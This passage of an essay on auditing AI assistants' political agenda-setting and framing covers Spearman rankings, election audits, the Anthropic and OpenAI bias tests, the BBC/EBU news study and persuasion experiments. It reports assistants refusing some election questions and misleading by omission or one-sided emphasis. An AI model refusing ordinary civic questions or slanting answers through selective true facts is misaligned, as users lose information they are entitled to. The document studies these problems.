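Suppose five issues rank from 1 to 5 in the news. Researchers give an assistant a conventional prompt, a question that says nothing about the user. They then try a personalised prompt, in which the user mentions that she is a teacher and worries about the environment.

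| Issue | Rank in the news | Rank, conventional prompt | d² | Rank, personalised prompt | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Crime | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Health | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Climate | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Schools | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Total | | | 4 | | 36 |

With five issues, n(n² − 1) = 5 × 24 = 120. For the conventional prompt, ρ = 1 − (6 × 4)/120 = 0.8, so the assistant's order of issues is close to the news order. For the personalised prompt, ρ = 1 − (6 × 36)/120 = −0.8, so the assistant's order is nearly the reverse of the news order.

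It is easy to read too much into either figure because each covers only five issues. Five issues can be ordered in 120 ways, and eight of those orderings match the news at least as well as the conventional prompt's did. A random ordering would therefore reach 0.8 or higher about once in 15 tries.

Rank correlation also ignores how much space each issue gets. If the news gives prices 30% of its space and four other issues 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%, and an assistant gives the same issues 90%, 4%, 3%, 2% and 1%, ρ is still 1 because the order is the same. Researchers should report the shares as well.

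The length of the list can matter even more. Suppose the coding scheme also includes five issues, such as fisheries and prisons, that neither the news nor the assistant mentions. These issues tie for last place in both rankings, which counts as agreement. With the standard adjustment for ties, the correlation for the personalised prompt rises from −0.8 to about +0.75, even though the answers are the same. Researchers should leave out issues that neither source covers, or at least report the correlation with and without them.

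### Google's agenda in 2020

Researchers compared search engines with the news before assistants became popular. Trielli and Diakopoulos used software to search Google for "Joe Biden" and "Donald Trump" every hour from 3 September to 3 November 2020, in a browser with no history. They collected the top ten ordinary results each time and sorted the pages' contents into groups of topics. The rank correlation between these groups in the search results and in news stories about the same candidate was 0.707 for Biden and 0.713 for Trump.

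Google's results put issues in roughly the same order of priority as the news media did. The amount of attention each issue got differed much more. Race and the environment made up a larger share of the search results than of the news, and health a smaller share. The results also differed by candidate, with elections as a topic accounting for 26.6% of the content in the Trump results and 3.3% in the Biden results.

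The researchers then added one of 22 problems from the Gallup list to each search, as in "Joe Biden Healthcare", to see how much control users had. Naming an issue raised its share of the results by an average of 11 percentage points for Biden and 14.4 for Trump, but the increases varied widely. The environment's share of the Biden results rose only from 8.1% to 9.9%. Immigration was absent from searches for the candidates' names alone, and reached 5.8% for Biden and 6.8% for Trump when the search included it. It had appeared in only 0.2% of the news stories, so voters who didn't already have immigration in mind were unlikely to come across it in either the news or the search results.

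Some issues came up in Google's results without being named in the search. Adding almost any problem to Biden's name increased the share of content about the economy, and so did adding most problems to Trump's. Candidates and journalists often connect other subjects to the economy, and the results seem to have reproduced those connections.

Trielli and Diakopoulos concluded that users could change the agenda, but only to a limited extent. After users added an issue, the ranking of topics was still significantly similar to the original in 7 of 22 cases for Biden and 11 of 22 for Trump. These counts probably understate the similarity, because with about a dozen topics even a correlation of 0.5 is not statistically significant.

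### Two elections in 2024

Damião and colleagues extended this kind of audit to assistants. In the weeks before the European Parliament election in June 2024 and the US presidential election in November, they collected about 4,360 first pages of results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, along with 205 answers from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Automated browsers did most of the searching, typing at a human pace through internet connections in five European countries and 15 US counties. Of the two assistants, only Copilot could search the web.

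The European part measured mentions of parties and politicians, not issues. When users asked questions such as "Who should I vote for in European elections 2024?", all four search engines mentioned the radical right more than any other political family. On Google, the radical right's share of mentions was 30 percentage points above its standing in the polls and 17 points above its share of news coverage. ChatGPT also mentioned the radical right more than polls or past results would suggest, but not more than the news did, so it was probably repeating an emphasis that editors had already chosen. ChatGPT and Copilot mentioned the Greens more than most of the comparisons would predict.

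In the United States, the researchers also asked the search engines about issues, for example "What issues should I care the most about during american elections?" They rated each issue by subtracting the share of Democrats who considered it important from the share of Republicans who did. 83% of Google's issue mentions were of issues that more Republicans than Democrats considered important. The other three search engines were fairly balanced.

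The figure for Google depends heavily on one issue, the economy. Damião and colleagues counted it as a Republican priority, although voters of both parties cared about it a great deal. A headline reporting that the economy was voters' top concern would therefore have counted toward the Republican side. Without the economy, the figure fell to 62%, which is still a tilt but a much smaller one.

Whether ChatGPT appears to tilt towards one party depends on the comparison. It mentioned issues of interest mainly to Republicans almost twice as often as those of interest mainly to Democrats. Compared with news coverage, however, it gave less space to issues that were moderately more important to Republicans and more to those that were moderately more important to Democrats. Compared with the surveys, it mentioned issues roughly in proportion to their importance to the whole population. In their discussion,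 Damião and colleagues group ChatGPT with Google as emphasising Republican priorities, but their comparison with the surveys gives little support for that. Copilot's answers were close to Bing's results and showed no significant tilt.

The assistants may appear balanced partly because of the format of their answers. A headline usually has room for one issue, while an assistant asked what matters most will often list eight or ten. Damião and colleagues counted each item once per answer, so education gets the same weight as the economy in a list that includes both, even if the economy comes first and takes up half the text.

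The evidence on assistants is also limited. Only 77 of the answers concerned the US election, and they came from four prompts. Both assistants refused to answer some election questions, at rates that varied by country, and the researchers left out queries that led to refusals. This omission matters for a study of agendas because a user who gets a refusal will have to get the agenda from another source.

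### Norway in 2025

The most direct comparison of assistants with the news is a study of the 2025 Norwegian parliamentary election. In a 2026 article in *Communication and Change*, Geiß compared the emphasis on issues, candidates and parties in chatbots' answers, search engines and news websites. He also tested how the chatbots' answers changed when the prompt included personal information.

Conventional prompts produced an agenda very similar to that of the search engines and the news sites, in both issues and candidates. The main difference was that the chatbots gave roughly equal attention to all the major parties, while the news concentrated on the large ones. This made smaller parties more visible than they were in the news, but apparently didn't change the order of the issues much.

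When the prompt mentioned a detail such as the user's occupation or ideology, the agenda shifted significantly, and the chatbots emphasised issues and parties particular to that prompt. Minici and colleagues, by contrast, found that describing the user made no significant difference to the sources that models cited. The two results are compatible because Minici and colleagues fixed the topic of each question, so a description of the user could not change which issues came up.

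Geiß also ran a small survey of voters and concluded that chatbots had little impact on the campaign at that point, because few people used them for it and those who did mostly wrote conventional prompts. This is a reasonable inference about what voters saw, but the survey did not measure whether their priorities changed. The conclusion may also become outdated quickly, because an assistant's saved memories can turn a conventional prompt into a personalised one, and a survey of how people word their prompts would miss this.

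A broader study of the same election supports the finding that voters still shared an agenda. Researchers analysed newspapers, television, social media and chatbot answers and combined the results with a survey, according to *Tradisjonelle medier setter fortsatt dagsorden i valgkampen* (2026), an article NTNU produced for the Norwegian research news site forskning.no. Hedvig Tønnesen, a media researcher at NTNU, said the channels ranked the campaign's issues somewhat differently but that most voters encountered a largely common agenda.

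These findings suggest that in 2025 Norwegian editors were still choosing most of the issues that chatbots put forward. The close match with the news means that developers had not changed the order of the issues much, deliberately or by accident, but it doesn't mean that they were unable to. The equal treatment of parties is a sign that they could, since something in the assistants' training, instructions or answer format had overridden the news media's emphasis.

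Geiß worries most that users and chatbots could together create "self-reinforcing spirals of partisan selectivity". A user who mentions a political leaning gets an answer about the issues that fit it, which may prompt more questions of the same kind. If Geiß is right, the result would be many separate agendas rather than a single one chosen by a developer.

### When the user chooses the subject

Most questions to assistants name a subject, and a good answer will stick to it. Researchers can measure relevance by checking whether the answer and its sources mention that subject, or by using software to compare their meaning with the question's. But a highly relevant answer shows only that the assistant followed the user's agenda. To measure the developer's influence over which issues come up, researchers have to find cases where the user left the assistant some choice of issue.

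Researchers can start with real questions from logs. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined users' conversations with AI around the time the Associated Press called the 2024 US presidential election. The share of conversations about the election rose abroad but did not jump among American users, probably because the campaign had already held their attention for months. Researchers who collected only the answers might have concluded that assistants outside the United States had started to promote the election, when in fact users had brought it up.

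To separate the issues an assistant adds from those users raise, researchers can code the issues in each question and answer, then count those that appear only in the answer. If 100 people ask about hospital waiting times and 40 answers bring up immigration, the assistant has linked the two issues 40 times. Sending the same questions to several assistants would show whether they all make that link. Trielli and Diakopoulos's result on the economy suggests that such additions can be common, at least in search. Few logged questions concern public affairs, so researchers would have to oversample those that do and then adjust the totals to reflect how rare they are.

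Vague questions give the developer the most room to influence which issues come up. "What's happening in the world?" leaves the selection to the assistant, whereas "What are the most important issues in the election?" invites it to repeat opinion polls. "What are the candidates' policies?" falls in between, because the candidates choose which policies to promote. Researchers should use several wordings and report the results separately, since an average would hide whether the assistant selects the issues or repeats someone else's selection. The importance of vague questions depends on how often people ask them, and about a third of chatbot news users told the Reuters Institute that they asked for the latest news.

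An assistant's suggestions for what to ask next can also change the subject. Auditors could begin with a question about hospital waiting times, accept the first suggestion after each answer, and record the issue at every step. If most of these conversations reached the cost of immigration within three steps, the assistant would be moving people toward that issue, even though each answer was relevant to its question. Repeating the audit with randomly chosen suggestions would test whether the result depended on the order in which they were listed. To estimate the effect in practice, researchers would also need data on how often users accept suggestions, which only the developer is likely to have.

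Unrequested briefings need a different test, because a new account has no chats, email or calendar for them to draw on. Researchers could set up test accounts with histories that are identical except that one user has often asked about crime and another about schools. They could then compare the issues in the accounts' briefings each morning. For more realistic but less controlled data, they could ask volunteers to donate their briefings and recent chats, as Dash and colleagues did with memories, and count the public issues in the briefings that the user had not recently raised.

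To estimate what a whole population sees, researchers have to weight each kind of prompt by how often people use it. If climate change takes up 10% of the space in answers to conventional prompts and 40% in answers to personalised ones, and 90% of prompts are conventional, its overall share is 13%. If half of the prompts were personalised, it would be 25%. This calculation needs usage data that outsiders mostly lack, and it works for one issue at a time.

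The average can also hide how much people's agendas differ. Suppose half of the users mostly get answers about climate change and the other half mostly get answers about crime. Together, their answers might rank the issues in the same order as the news, with a rank correlation of 1, although nobody in either group received the same mix as a newspaper reader. Researchers should compare each user's agenda with the news and with other users' agendas before averaging.

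## Measuring how assistants frame an issue

Two assistants can give an issue the same amount of space and still leave users with opposite ideas of what the problem is. To measure this, researchers record which causes, affected groups, harms and remedies each answer includes, in what order, and with what qualifications. They also have to record what each answer leaves out, which is harder because the answer alone doesn't show what is missing.

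### Two accurate answers about a rent cap

Suppose that a city capped rent increases in 2024 and that two assistants describe the policy.

Answer A: "The city has capped rent increases at 3% a year since 2024. Rents had been rising by 9% a year. Over the next two years, evictions for unpaid rent fell by a fifth. Tenants' groups want the city to extend the cap to furnished flats."

Answer B: "The city has capped rent increases at 3% a year since 2024. Over the next two years, applications to build flats fell by a quarter. Landlords' groups want the city to exempt new buildings."

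Suppose also that every statement is true, but neither answer mentions that evictions fell by almost as much in nearby cities without a cap, or that interest rates doubled over the same two years, which discouraged building everywhere.

| What the coder records | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Fast-rising rents | Too little building |
| Implied cause | Landlords' increases | The cap |
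| Group in view | Tenants | Landlords and builders |
| Effect of the cap | Fewer evictions | Fewer new flats |
| Remedy | Extend the cap | Exempt new buildings |
| First fact after the description | Rents rose 9% a year | Building applications fell |
| Qualifications | None | None |
| Left out | Fall in building; evictions fell elsewhere too | Earlier rent rises; fall in evictions; interest rates |

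A fact-checker would pass both answers. Neither states that the cap caused anything, but readers will probably assume it did, because each mentions a change right after the policy. Each also omits the fact that would make readers doubt that link. Camargo gives a similar pair of frames for regulation in general, one about consumer protection and accountability and the other about compliance costs and lost flexibility, and points out that a system can favour either without inventing anything.

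### Checking answers against a list of arguments

Using only the answers, a coder can fill in every row of the table except the last. The last row requires a reference set, a list of the facts and arguments that a full answer could have included. Researchers might compile one from parliamentary debates, expert reviews or each side's campaign material.

Researchers can then calculate two scores, balance and coverage. If the list has six arguments for the rent cap and six against, and an answer includes four for and one against, its balance is (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6, where 0 is even and 1 is entirely in favour. Its coverage, the share of listed arguments it includes, is 5 out of 12, or 42%. An answer with a single argument for the cap would have a balance of 1 and coverage of 8%. Short answers tend to look more one-sided, so researchers should compare answers of similar length or report both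 scores.

As with a list of issues, the result depends on how the list of arguments is divided. Splitting "the cap deters building" into separate arguments about builders, lenders and landowners will make answers that make the point once look incomplete. Arguments also go out of date as a debate moves on.

Opinion polls give researchers a reference they don't have to write themselves. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes OpinionQA, a tool Shibani Santurkar and colleagues used to compare language models' leanings with public opinion. OpinionQA measures opinions rather than framing, so a model could match the average American on every poll question and still describe rent caps only from the landlords' side.

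### Paired prompts

Researchers can avoid an outside reference by comparing an assistant's answers with each other. They request the same kind of help for two opposing sides, such as one essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and another defending Republican policy, and check whether the answers are equally good.

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) used this method with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts covered nine types of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes and questions about evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's own models, graded each pair of answers on three measures. The first, "even-handedness", was whether the answers for both sides had similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The other two were whether an answer acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused the request.

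Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%. Anthropic regards these four as similar. GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of answers. Llama 4 refused most often, in 9% of cases.

The scores are a weaker basis for comparing companies than they appear. Anthropic ran its own models with the current Claude system prompt, which included instructions to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini with no system prompt. It acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably affect the results. GPT-5's score therefore applies to the model without a system prompt, and ChatGPT users may have received different answers. Gemini ranked first without a system prompt, so the lack of one evidently did not keep every model from scoring well.

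A more basic limitation is that the method tests whether a model treats two sides alike, not whether each user gets a balanced answer. Suppose an assistant gives opponents of the rent cap three strong paragraphs against it and supporters three strong paragraphs in favour. It would score very well on even-handedness, although neither group would have seen the other side's arguments. The measure of opposing views should detect this, but it is hard to interpret when many of the prompts ask for persuasive essays, which can reasonably be one-sided.

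Anthropic also averaged all topics equally, so a minor controversy counted as much as the economy. The prompts mostly concerned American politics, and each conversation had only one question and answer.

### OpenAI's test of political bias

OpenAI's researchers tried to get closer to ordinary use in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). They wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, drawn mainly from US party platforms and cultural disputes. Each topic had five versions of a question, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. The neutral question about the border asked about its role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while one of the charged versions described an invasion.

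GPT-5 thinking, a version of OpenAI's own model, then scored each answer from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one legitimate perspective at the expense of others
- refusing a political question without good reason.

The fourth, which OpenAI calls asymmetric coverage, is the closest to framing. It was one of the three most common problems, along with personal opinions and amplification.

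OpenAI found little bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. Strongly charged liberal questions produced the least neutral answers. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models, the worst of which, o3, scored 0.138. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero, so a small score may reflect a strict grader as much as a biased model.

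OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. Most of those answers have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of them did, up to 1% of political answers could show signs of bias under the same estimate. The evaluation also excluded behaviour related to web search, which matters a lot for questions about current events.

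### When the grader is also a contestant

In both tests, the grading model was also one of the models being graded. A grader may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own, and it cannot penalise an omission it does not detect.

Anthropic checked for this by having other models grade some of the answers. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85% of the time. As with the coding of rare issues, these percentages overstate the graders' reliability if most pairs pass. If each grader passed 90% of pairs, Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, would be about 0.56 for the two models and 0.17 for the humans. The models would still agree more than the humans, but they could both be wrong, since they were trained on much of the same text.

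The grader models' disagreements are more informative. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of answers that Claude failed, in which both sides got a helpful answer but one was clearer or more persuasive, with better evidence. Graders can easily agree about refusals but are less reliable on differences in emphasis, which a study of framing most needs to detect.

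The companies also had reasons to want good scores. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published its results while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". A company that tests itself chooses the topics, the scoring rules and the grader, and decides whether anyone sees the results. Anthropic reduced this problem by releasing its questions and grading instructions, so others could rerun the test, and by publishing results in which two competitors scored higher. OpenAI published sample questions and a simplified version of its grading instructions.

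Both sets of results date from late 2025, and both companies have since released newer models. Outsiders can rerun Anthropic's test on those models, though they would also need to update the topics.

### What users perceive as slanted

In an independent study, political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. A small change to the prompt made many of the models seem more neutral to users, and more users trusted the result.

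This finding is compatible with OpenAI's very low estimate because the two studies measured different things. OpenAI counted violations of its own rules across all traffic, while Hall and his coauthors asked people how political answers came across. People can see slant in an answer that only reports evidence they dislike, and they can miss slant that is there. For example, someone who reads only Answer B about the rent cap can't tell that evictions fell, and might well call the answer neutral.

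Expectations can affect ratings too. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) showed 162 people a web page that accurately described, oversold or undersold their assigned model. After three tasks with the model, people's ratings of its usefulness and intelligence still reflected the description. The experiment concerned ability rather than politics, but a user who has often heard that chatbots are left-wing may likewise rate their answers as more left-wing. Studies of perceived slant should therefore hide which company made the model.

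Hall's result also suggests that developers can use a short instruction to change how slanted an assistant seems to its users, whether or not the new answers give a fuller account of the issue.

### Errors of fact and errors of emphasis

Professional journalists are better placed than ordinary users to notice an omission. The largest study to use them as reviewers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), led by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and some added questions of their own. The questions came from audience searches, such as how Trump calculated his tariffs. 271 journalists reviewed about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

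Overall, 45% of answers to the shared questions had at least one significant problem. That figure combines very different faults, and an answer could have several.

| What journalists judged | Answers with a significant problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% | Perplexity credited a German news site with a description of Viktor Orbán's rule that was not on the cited page |
| Accuracy | 20% | Gemini denied that NASA astronauts had been stuck in space |
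| Context | 14% | Copilot cited a radio debate on Chinese exports and left out one of the two sides |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | Copilot repeated the White House's account of its tariffs as if nobody disputed it |
| Editorialising | 6% of answers using the broadcaster's content | ChatGPT called Trump's tariff methods "simplistic", a word its source had not used |

Only the last three rows concern framing. The first two would matter even if an assistant had no influence over how people saw an issue. Gemini accounts for much of the headline figure because 72% of its answers had significant sourcing problems. On context, it did only slightly worse than ChatGPT and Perplexity. Copilot was the weakest on context, at 23%, which the Swedish broadcaster SVT thought was probably because Copilot's answers were the shortest.

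An answer can mislead by omission even if every statement in it is accurate. When asked whether climate change was getting better, ChatGPT said that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or 11%. The source had recorded 219 disasters but had enough information to study only 29 of them, and it found that climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. Omitting the 29 made strong evidence look weak. A careful fact-checker could have caught the incorrect word "analysed", but an answer that said "recorded" would have been accurate and just as misleading.

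The journalists did not apply the same criteria to their own broadcasters' articles, so we don't know how often a short news report written by a person would fail on context. They also worked for organisations with an interest in the outcome, and CBC/Radio-Canada was suing OpenAI at the time. They probably did not all apply the same standards, since the share of answers with a significant context problem ranged from 4% to 24% between broadcasters. The prompts asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own content where possible, which most people don't do when they ask about the news.

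The only comparison over time comes from the BBC, whose journalists found significant problems in 51% of answers in their first study and 37% in this one. The EBU does not appear to have repeated the international study in 2026, since it was still citing the 2025 figures in July (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). A narrower test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, suggests that chatbots now handle some kinds of falsehood well. Its questions were based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked these stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, 2026). The test measured accuracy, but a chatbot that correctly rejects a false story about a war can still describe the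 war mainly through one side's losses.

### The same question in another language

Two broadcasters in the BBC and EBU study asked AI assistants whether Trump was starting a trade war. ChatGPT's answer to Radio-Canada was that he was, mainly against Canada and Mexico. Perplexity's answer to the Belgian broadcaster VRT was that the main target was the European Union. Each answer focused on the user's own region, as a local editor might have done. But the answers came from different assistants, in different languages, with instructions to use different broadcasters' material, so it is impossible to tell which of these caused the difference.

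A better design changes only the language. *AI chatbot accountability in the age of algorithmic gatekeeping* (2025) compared how search engine chatbots handled political information about Taiwan's 2024 presidential election in five languages. The election is a demanding test because Taiwan's status is disputed. An assistant that answers in Chinese may retrieve pages from Taiwan or from mainland China, which describe the same candidates in different terms, and an answer in a European language may rely on a few reports by foreign correspondents. Even when every version gets the candidates and the date right, one might present the vote as a choice about relations with Beijing and another as a choice about wages and housing.

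Answers may reasonably differ between languages, since readers in Taipei and Berlin need different background. To tell useful adaptation from distortion, researchers would have to translate the answers into one language, code them against the same list of arguments, and have people who know each country's politics judge whether a missing point mattered there. Translation can remove loaded words, so at least some of the coding should use the original answers.

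### Can an answer be neutral?

All these methods need a standard of neutrality, but Anthropic concedes that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". The two main candidates are balancing political camps and weighting views by the evidence for them.

The case for balance is strongest where people disagree about values. Evidence might establish how many evictions a rent cap prevented and how many flats it stopped builders from building, but it cannot establish how to weigh one against the other. An assistant that settles this question for millions of people takes over a decision that belongs to voters. Researchers can test for balance by asking each side's supporters whether they recognise and would endorse the account of their own view. Anthropic has made meeting this standard a goal for Claude.

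The weakness of measuring balance between political camps is that someone has to choose the camps. Two may be enough for the United States but not for a country with six parties in parliament. Party positions also change. If one party adopts a more extreme position on rents, the midpoint moves toward it even though nothing about housing has changed. Balance can mislead people about facts too, since an answer that gives equal space to the views that humans are and are not warming the climate would misrepresent what scientists have found.

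Covering each position in proportion to the evidence for it avoids that error. If nine of ten good studies found that rent caps reduce building, an answer should make that clear, even if one camp would prefer it not to. But the evidence covers only what someone has studied, and in 2024 that included just 29 of 219 weather disasters. Somebody also has to judge which studies are good. And this rule doesn't determine whether evictions or building should come first, because that depends on which matters more.

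The standards of proportion and impartial news conflicted in a climate change example from the BBC and EBU study. Gemini's answer to the German broadcaster ARD said it was crucial to limit the rise in temperatures, and the evaluator marked this as editorialising. The answer was fair by the standard of proportion, because the scientific case for serious harm from warming is very strong. It did not meet the standard of impartial news, because "crucial" is a judgement about what people should do and the answer attributed that judgement to ARD.

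It therefore makes sense to apply proportion to claims about what is true and balance to claims about what matters or what to do. Both companies' rules come close to this. Anthropic asks Claude to represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, and OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where several legitimate viewpoints exist. The hard part is then deciding which questions are settled and which views are legitimate, and at present the developer decides. Researchers can make that decision visible by coding the two kinds of claim separately and publishing a list of the questions they treated as settled.

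Neither standard can make a single short answer fully neutral, because some fact has to come first. A newspaper can lead with evictions on Monday and housing construction on Thursday, and its regular readers see both. If an assistant opened half its answers about the rent cap with evictions and half with construction, it would be balanced overall, but a user who asked only once would see one opening. An audit should therefore report how often each frame appears when the question is repeated many times, as well as how balanced the individual answers are.

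## Testing whether assistants change what users think important

An audit can show that an assistant keeps leading with housing, but only a study of its users can show whether they come to think housing is more important. Such a study has to separate three effects. Suppose a woman asks an assistant for the news every morning, and its answers lead with housing for a month. If she comes to support a rent cap she used to oppose, her opinion has changed. If she used to name crime as the city's biggest problem and now names housing, her ranking of issues has changed, which is agenda-setting. If she now judges the mayor mostly on housing, her standard for judging politicians has changed, which is priming.

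Priming is the hardest effect to spot because no single survey answer reveals it. Suppose a resident rates the mayor 8 out of 10 on housing and 4 on crime. If housing counts for 20% of her overall rating and crime for 80%, that rating is 4.8. If housing comes to count for half, it rises to 6, although she thinks no better of the mayor's record on either issue. Researchers can detect this, as they did in New Haven, by comparing how closely ratings on one issue predict overall ratings in groups that saw different news.

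The effects can also go in opposite directions. A month of answers about how well the rent cap is working might make her support the cap more and worry about housing less, much as *Bild*'s optimistic coverage made its readers worry less about eastern Germany. A researcher who asked only about the cap would miss the fall in concern. Nearly all the experiments on AI and politics so far measured opinions, so they have the same gap.

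### Dutch users of Google Assistant

The closest thing to an agenda-setting study of assistant users relies on data from October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. For *Hey Google, What is in the News?*, Resendez, Araujo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 352 people in the Netherlands every day for a week. They grouped participants by their main news channel, which was Google Assistant, the voice assistant on Google's phones and speakers, for 112 people, Facebook for 126, and the website of the public broadcaster NOS for 114. Each day, participants listed the five most important issues facing the country and the five most important in the news.

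Two trained students labelled each answer with a broad topic and a specific event. They labelled "Ajax", a common answer, as sport and as an Ajax football match. The researchers then listed each day's five most-named issues, once for all participants and once for each channel, and checked whether each person's answers were on the lists. The two questions, two levels of detail and two lists gave them eight measures of how far people agreed about what was important.

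Google Assistant users tended to agree least with one another about the top issues, and NOS and Facebook users hardly differed in how much they agreed. The researchers had expected NOS users to agree most, because a few editors choose the same stories for everyone, and Facebook users to agree least, because each has a different feed, with Google Assistant users in between. They had also expected trust in a channel, and attention to its news, to strengthen the transfer of issues from channel to user, but found no consistent evidence of either.

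Google Assistant may have given its users more varied news, which would fit the worry that assistants break up a shared agenda. But people who relied on a voice assistant for news in 2021 were probably unusual to begin with. The study did not assign people to use one, and the researchers adjusted for age, education and political interest but could not adjust for every difference between users and non-users. Many of the measured differences were also small, with overlapping margins of error.

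Resendez and colleagues also did not record what news Google Assistant gave people, so they could not check whether users took their issues from it. However, the survey found that its users did not agree with one another more than other people did, which suggests that Google was not pushing the same few issues at everyone.

The survey provides little evidence about today's assistants, because in 2021 Google Assistant chose which outlets and snippets people heard but did not write its own account of events from several sources. *Speaking the news* (2024), the doctoral thesis that includes the survey, cautiously concludes that such assistants "can potentially influence issue salience".

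### One-sided summaries above the search results

Ordinary users are more likely to see an AI summary in a search engine than to ask a chatbot for news. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested how such summaries affect opinions. In April 2025 they showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had 12 results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral.

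About 400 people saw only the results. The others also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to emphasise either the benefits or the harms. The summary appeared at the top or in the middle of the page, making four versions in all. It used only information from the results, so everyone had access to the same facts and the summary changed only which ones stood out.

The table shows how far people's views moved toward the summary's side, compared with people who saw no summary. All scales had six points.

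| What people rated | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Intention to use it | 0.15 (could be chance) | 0.35 |
| Support for related policies | 0.06 (could be chance) | 0.34 |

Attitudes shifted by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small to moderate but striking for a text that people can read in half a minute. A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle, though when the researchers tested summaries of harms and benefits separately, only the summaries of harms showed a clear difference. The summaries of benefits worked best on people who knew little about the topic, as the defence stories did in New Haven.

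Of all the AI experiments with clear results, this one comes closest to ordinary use, since participants were browsing a search page and nobody was arguing with them. Unlike in a real search, however, they could not click on the results, the web addresses were invented, and the survey followed immediately. The experiment also shows only what a one-sided summary can do, and most real summaries give more than one side.

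The experiment by Xu and colleagues could not have detected agenda-setting even if they had asked participants how important each issue was. Everyone assigned the topic of raw milk, including the comparison group, saw a full page of results about it. The design tests the effects of framing an issue that people are already reading about. A test of agenda-setting needs a comparison group that does not get the extra emphasis on the issue.

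### Chatbots told to change minds

In December 2025, *Nature* and *Science* published two much larger experiments. In the *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a set position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

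A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, and an August 2024 version by 8.6. The two versions are thought to be the same size, so the difference probably came from how OpenAI post-trained them. Giving the models personal information about the user added about 0.4 points. Telling them to supply facts and evidence moved opinions more than simply telling them to be persuasive (10.6 points versus 8.3), but settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

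A single written message is closer than a conversation to what most people get from an assistant. Conversations with GPT-4o were 2.9 points (41%) more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, which implies that the message moved opinions by about seven points.

In the *Nature* study *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that promoted either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump two months before the 2024 US election. According to Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten points. In *AI chatbots can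 persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the realistic effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of vote choice.

Much of the effect here also depended on facts. In Canada, a chatbot promoting the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre raised the share of people intending to vote for him by 7.2 points, but by only 2.5 when the researchers told it not to use facts. David Rand, a senior author of both papers, told Waldron that "arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". If selecting true facts is enough to change a voter's preference, a developer can influence voters without making false claims.

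Both studies measured opinions. Lin and colleagues recorded candidate preference, voting intentions, trust in AI and feelings about the parties. They also asked how much a candidate's policy positions mattered to people's vote, but used this as background information, not as an outcome. Their results could therefore include priming they could not detect. A Trump supporter's preference score for Harris could rise after a conversation about health care either because she changed her mind about Harris's plans or because she started to give health care more weight relative to the economy.

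### The trouble of getting voters to talk

People in these experiments had signed up and were being paid. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) at Yale ask what happens when people haven't signed up and aren't paid. They start from the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it.

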